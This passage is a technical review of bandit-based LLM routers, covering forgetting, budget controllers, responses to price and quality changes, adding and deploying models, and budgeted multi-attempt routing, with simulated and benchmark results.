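The same factor widens the posterior in Thompson Sampling. If the router multiplies the counts of passes and failures by 0.997 at every request, the neglected model's record of 600 passes and 400 failures shrinks to about 1.5 and 1.0 after 2,000 requests in which it isn't used. A draw from its posterior then exceeds 0.8 about 14% of the time, so the router will soon test the model again.

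A sliding window discards everything older than a fixed number of requests instead of gradually reducing its weight. Xia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Which LLM to Play?*, credit Garivier and Moulines with discounted and sliding-window UCB, and Trovo and co-authors with sliding-window Thompson Sampling. A neural bandit can keep only recent answers in its replay buffer and retrain on those. MixLLM also relies on periodic retraining rather than explicit forgetting.

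A third approach keeps all the data until something changes. Xia and colleagues designed TI-UCB for an operator who fine-tunes a model each time it is selected, so that its reward rises with use and then levels off. TI-UCB fits a straight line to each model's rewards and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It also predicts the next reward twice, from the latest window of answers and from the window before it. If the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, it discards that model's history. This suits an operator who is training a small model to replace an expensive one. Commercial models, however, change whether or not the router calls them, and TI-UCB can't detect a change in a model that receives no calls.

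Forgetting makes reward estimates less precise even when nothing changes. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 and a model gets a third of the traffic. At γ = 0.997, the standard error of its average never falls below about 0.009. This is as large as the gap between Mistral and Gemini, so no amount of traffic would reliably separate them. In Taberner-Miller's tuning runs, however, forgetting lowered her measure of quality across budgets by only about 0.08%. Choosing γ is still hard because its theoretical value depends on the number of future changes, which operators don't know.

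### Why forgetting raises spending

LinUCB's bonus is α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). If a model goes unused for s requests, forgetting multiplies its A by γˢ, and its bonus grows by a factor of γ^(−s/2). At γ = 0.997, that factor is 1.6 after 333 requests and 4.5 after 1,000. In Taberner-Miller's router, the factor stops growing after roughly 1,760 requests, when it reaches the cap of about 14 mentioned earlier. Without a cap, an unused model's bonus would eventually outweigh any price penalty.

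In a router that penalises cost, the rarely chosen models are usually the expensive ones, so forgetting shifts exploration towards the calls that cost most. With a ceiling of $0.0003 per request, one call to Gemini uses up the budget for 50 requests. If noisy estimates and a larger bonus send just 2% of the traffic to Gemini, those calls use up the entire budget.

Taberner-Miller therefore combines forgetting with a budget controller. The operator sets a ceiling B on the average cost per request, and the router calls the model with the highest value of

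xᵀθ̂ + bonus − (0.3 + λₜ) · price,

where price is on her logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. After each request, the controller updates a running average of cost and then the penalty:

c̄ₜ = 0.95 c̄ₜ₋₁ + 0.05 cₜ,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + 0.05 (c̄ₜ/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5.

Overspending raises λ and underspending lowers it. While λ is above zero, the router also excludes every model whose price exceeds the highest price in the pool divided by 1 + λ. As written, this rule excludes the most expensive model after even slight overspending.

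Suppose the running average equals the ceiling of $0.00066, λ is zero, and the router calls Gemini once at $0.015. The running average jumps to $0.0014, and λ rises to 0.05, which bars Gemini. If the next requests go to Llama, λ peaks at about 0.38 and returns to zero about 35 requests later, when Gemini becomes available again.

The usual theory of bandits with budgets does not cover this controller, partly because of its smoothing and logarithmic prices, so the evidence that it works comes from simulations. In these, average cost exceeded the ceiling by at most about 4%. The ceiling applies to cost per request, so a surge in traffic can still push the monthly bill over a fixed budget.

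Taberner-Miller chose UCB over Thompson Sampling because UCB's deterministic score interacts more predictably with the cost penalty, but she does not test a Thompson Sampling version. Her argument is plausible, since a random draw can select an expensive model by chance. However, her controller corrects for past spending whatever caused it, and the difference between the two methods might be small if the spread of the draws were as small as her exploration bonus.

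### A price cut and its reversal

Taberner-Miller's tests of change have three phases of 608 prompts each. Conditions are normal in the first phase and change in the second. The third phase restores normal conditions and repeats the prompts from the first. In the price test, Gemini's price fell to $0.10 per million tokens, the bottom of the price scale. The table shows spending before the price cut and after its reversal, as a multiple of the ceiling.

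| Router | $0.0003: before | after | $0.00066: before | after | $0.0019: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, fixed penalty | 1.07 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| Fixed penalty, told of price changes | 1.07 | 1.44 | 0.57 | 2.14 | 3.07 | 0.94 |
| Forgetting, no controller | 2.62 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 4.13 | 3.08 | 4.93 |
| Forgetting with controller | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

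With forgetting but no controller, the router overspent by a factor of up to 5.5. It overspent even before any price changed, so the price change explains only part of the overspending. Giving the router the new prices did not solve the problem, because a fixed penalty does not adjust to how much the router has spent.

With the controller, the price cut also raised the router's average quality, by 0.071 at the tightest ceiling and by 0.018 at the loosest, where the router could already afford some Gemini calls.

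### A silent loss of quality

In the second test, Mistral's average quality fell to 0.75, about 18% below normal. Its price stayed the same, so the router could detect the change only from the rewards. At the middle ceiling of $0.00066, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%.

That response was incomplete. Llama averages 0.793 at an eighteenth of Mistral's price, so a router choosing by averages alone should have dropped Mistral almost entirely. The 50% probably includes the requests Mistral received before the router reacted, and Mistral may still have been the better choice for some prompts.

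After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality reached 97.5% of its original level. The router can detect a drop in a popular model's quality more easily than a recovery because it already calls that model often. To detect a recovery, it has to call a model that looks poor, and the price penalty can outweigh the exploration bonus that would prompt such a call.

Taberner-Miller repeated the test with losses of different sizes. After losses of up to about 17%, the router returned to at least 97% of its original quality within 608 prompts after conditions returned to normal. After losses of up to about 30%, it reached that level within 1,216 prompts. After the largest losses, it was back to about 90% of its original quality within 608 prompts and 93% within 1,216.

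A router without a budget lost almost no quality because it moved requests to Gemini, but its costs rose by 24%. Its operator might therefore first notice the problem on the bill.

These simulations score every answer. Because her forgetting factor applies at every request, scored or not, a service that scores one answer in ten would have only about 33 scored answers' worth of evidence, spread over all its models. To keep more evidence, it would need a γ closer to one, which would make it react more slowly to changes.

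### Adding a new model

A new model is a problem for a router that explores very little. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, LinUCB would predict a reward of zero for it and add a bonus of about 0.05 on a typical prompt, while established models score around 0.9, so the router would never call it. UCB1 would send a new model too many requests. By the earlier calculation for the three-model pool, if a model of Llama's quality arrived after 100,000 requests, UCB1 would send it roughly the next 900 in a row.

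Taberner-Miller forces the router to send 20 requests to each new model, after which it chooses by the usual scores. When she added Gemini-2.5-Flash to the pool as a good and cheap model, the router began using it regularly within about 142 requests in all 80 runs (20 seeds at each of four budget levels). Its share of requests settled at only about 10% with a loose budget and 4% with a tight one. The controller limited its use under tight budgets when she made it expensive, and the router rejected it in every run when she made it cheap but poor.

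### Choosing which models to keep deployed

Adding a model may also mean removing another. An operator who hosts models can run only so many at once, and cloud services limit the number of deployments per customer. Li and Li (2025), in *Keeping Up with the Models*, address this with an algorithm called StageRoute. It divides time into stages and works at two levels:

1. At the start of each stage, it chooses up to M models to deploy, assuming the highest plausible reward and lowest plausible cost for each. The choice maximises expected reward within an average budget and a limit on each model's share of traffic.
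2. For every request, it solves the same problem over the deployed models only. The solution is a set of probabilities, from which it draws the model to call.

With known averages, no binding traffic limits and a budget of $0.0019 per request, about 9.5% of requests to the three-model pool would go to Gemini and 90.5% to Mistral. Sending some requests to Gemini uses the full budget but raises average quality by less than 0.001.

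StageRoute's regret compares its total reward with that of an optimal policy that knows every model's average reward and cost and chooses afresh at each stage from all the models released by then. The comparison therefore gets harder as better models appear. For N models and K stages, the regret bound is, apart from constants and logarithms,

√(MKT) + NT/(MK).

The first term is the regret from having to estimate rewards and costs. The second is the regret from the delay while new models wait for a deployment slot. More stages shorten the wait but raise the first term. With T^(1/3) stages and N^(2/3) slots, both terms equal N^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million requests and 15 models, this gives 100 stages, about six slots and a regret of about 25,000.

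Li and Li also prove that no algorithm can achieve better than T^(2/3) regret in general. In their construction, a slightly better model appears every T^(2/3) requests, with a lead of about T^(−1/3). Detecting a lead of that size takes about T^(2/3) requests, and by then the next model has arrived.

A simulation started with six of its 15 models available and added another every 1,000 requests. StageRoute came close to the optimal policy and had much lower regret than a rule that deployed the models with the best ratio of reward to cost. Its advantage was largest when only a few models could be deployed at once, and both methods did well when the limit was ten. StageRoute also beat the ratio rule on RouterBench data, where the budget was $0.0002 per request and only two of the eleven models cost less than that on average.

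StageRoute handles a changing pool of models, but it assumes that each model's average stays fixed. It also ignores the prompt. Li and Li point out that if there are more kinds of request than slots, regret can grow in proportion to T, because some kinds will always lack a suitable model.

### When each answer changes the next prompt

In a conversation, the router's choices can change later requests, because a user who tries again may include the failed answer in the prompt. Poon and colleagues compare each attempt with the best model for the current prompt, and call the total shortfall in expected reward myopic regret.

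A router with no myopic regret can still choose badly when its choice affects later attempts. Suppose model A succeeds 50% of the time, but its failed answers confuse the next attempt, which then succeeds only 20% of the time. Model B succeeds 45% of the time, and if it fails, the next attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Over two attempts, starting with A succeeds 60% of the time and starting with B succeeds 72.5% of the time, but a router that minimises myopic regret starts with A because A is more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

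Poon and colleagues also propose two versions for users who set a budget per query. The budget-aware version divides each model's optimistic reward estimate by its lowest plausible cost and calls the affordable model with the highest ratio. The knapsack version finds the set of models that fits the budget and has the highest total score, then calls the strongest model in that set first.

They tested six models on questions from MMLU-Pro, AIME, GPQA and MATH500, with up to four attempts each. The table averages the four tests.

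| Method | Accuracy | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| MetaLLM | 57.3% | $0.00045 |
| MixLLM | 64.3% | $0.00227 |
| LinUCB, no budget | 72.0% | $0.00151 |
| LinUCB, budget-aware | 69.2% | $0.00026 |
| LinUCB, knapsack | 74.8% | $0.00033 |

The knapsack version gave a correct first answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 47.9% for LinUCB without a budget. Calling a strong model first avoided paying for failed attempts. The budget-aware version became less accurate when its budget rose above about $0.0035, as one would expect from a rule that ranks models by quality per dollar. In the three-model pool, Llama has 16 times as much quality per dollar as Mistral, so such a rule, given each model's average quality and cost, would choose Llama at any budget.

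The comparison with MetaLLM and MixLLM favours the new methods, because those two had to retry the same model with the same prompt after a failure. The single-model results are also hard to reconcile with the rest. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the six models' individual accuracies add up to 60%, yet the knapsack version answered 60.4% correctly on the first attempt. This would require the models to solve almost entirely different problems and the router to pick the right model nearly every time. More likely, the single-model tests used different conditions.

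### One budget for the whole stream

A router that stays within its budget on every query can still exhaust its monthly budget. In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each router a fixed budget for a stream of tasks. Service stopped after the first call that brought total spending to or above the budget, and every later task counted as unsolved. Each task allowed up to four attempts. The models ran live on 400 MATH500 problems and 358 GPQA questions.

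They compared five routers. Greedy LinUCB ignores cost. The budget-aware and knapsack versions are those of Poon and colleagues. The fourth is ParetoBandit, Taberner-Miller's router. The fifth is their own, ADP-HT, which scores each model as

optimistic chance of success − λ · (high estimate of cost / allowance for this task).

The cost estimate guards against unusually long answers. The allowance depends on the money left per remaining task, and λ rises after expensive calls. After a failure, ADP-HT retries only if the best score is above a threshold that rises with each attempt. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over five runs.

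| Test | Budget | Greedy | Budget-aware | Knapsack | ParetoBandit | ADP-HT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | $0.025 | 31.0 | 96.6 | 100.8 | 79.6 | 216.2 |
| MATH500 | $0.05 | 53.0 | 197.0 | 191.0 | 151.0 | 261.4 |
| MATH500 | $0.125 | 103.0 | 313.8 | 329.2 | 329.6 | 339.0 |
| MATH500 | $0.60 | 375.4 | 355.8 | 384.4 | 384.4 | 387.0 |
| GPQA | $0.025 | 10.4 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | $0.05 | 16.2 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 132.4 |
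| GPQA | $0.125 | 38.8 | 142.2 | 137.4 | 150.8 | 184.2 |
| GPQA | $1.00 | 269.4 | 250.4 | 258.6 | 264.0 | 268.6 |

At the smallest budget, greedy LinUCB ran out of money early, so it solved about a seventh as many MATH500 problems as ADP-HT. At the largest budgets, it came close to ADP-HT on MATH500 and matched it on GPQA. Not accounting for future spending therefore does serious harm only when money is likely to run out. The standard UCB, LinUCB, Thompson Sampling and neural scores don't account for it, since none of them depends on the remaining budget or number of tasks.

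A fixed penalty for average cost doesn't solve the problem, because the right penalty depends on how much service could still be lost. Qin and colleagues give an example with a budget of 7.5. A predictable model costs 4 and succeeds 75% of the time. A risky model always succeeds and usually costs 1, but one call in five costs 9 and ends the service. The risky model succeeds more often and costs less on average (2.6 against 4), so every fixed penalty favours it. Yet with three tasks left, starting with the predictable model solves 2.55 tasks on average, while starting with the risky one solves 2.44. Working through the other cases shows that the risky model is the better first choice with one or two tasks left, the predictable one with three to six, and the risky one again with seven.

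On the live tests, much of ADP-HT's advantage came from its retry threshold, which determines when it gives up on a problem. In separate runs at $0.05, removing the threshold cut the number of solved MATH500 problems from 291 to 192 and of GPQA questions from 130 to 63. The budget-aware and knapsack versions, which have no such threshold, solved about as many as ADP-HT did without it.

The ParetoBandit results are weak evidence of how Taberner-Miller's router would perform with its own settings. Qin and colleagues ran it with an exploration setting of 1.0, a hundred times the value she chose. They also set its target cost per call by dividing the remaining budget as if every remaining task would take four attempts, although many need only one.

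ADP-HT also led at tight budgets on RouterBench, where each of the roughly 29,200 test prompts allowed one call and no retries. With $1.50, it reached a total score of 9,827, compared with 6,982 for the knapsack version and 1,283 for greedy LinUCB. With $80, greedy LinUCB scored 20,341, slightly more than ADP-HT's 20,200, while ParetoBandit and the budget-aware version underspent and reached 15,893 and 15,020.

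Always using the same model is hard to beat here too. Based on Sridhar and colleagues' averages for RouterBench, sending every prompt to GPT-3.5 would cost about $7 and score about 18,100. None of the five routers scored more than 17,294 with $7, and ADP-HT reached only 17,703 with $8.86. An operator would have to know in advance that GPT-3.5 was the right model for that budget, but could find this out with a small trial on stored prompts.
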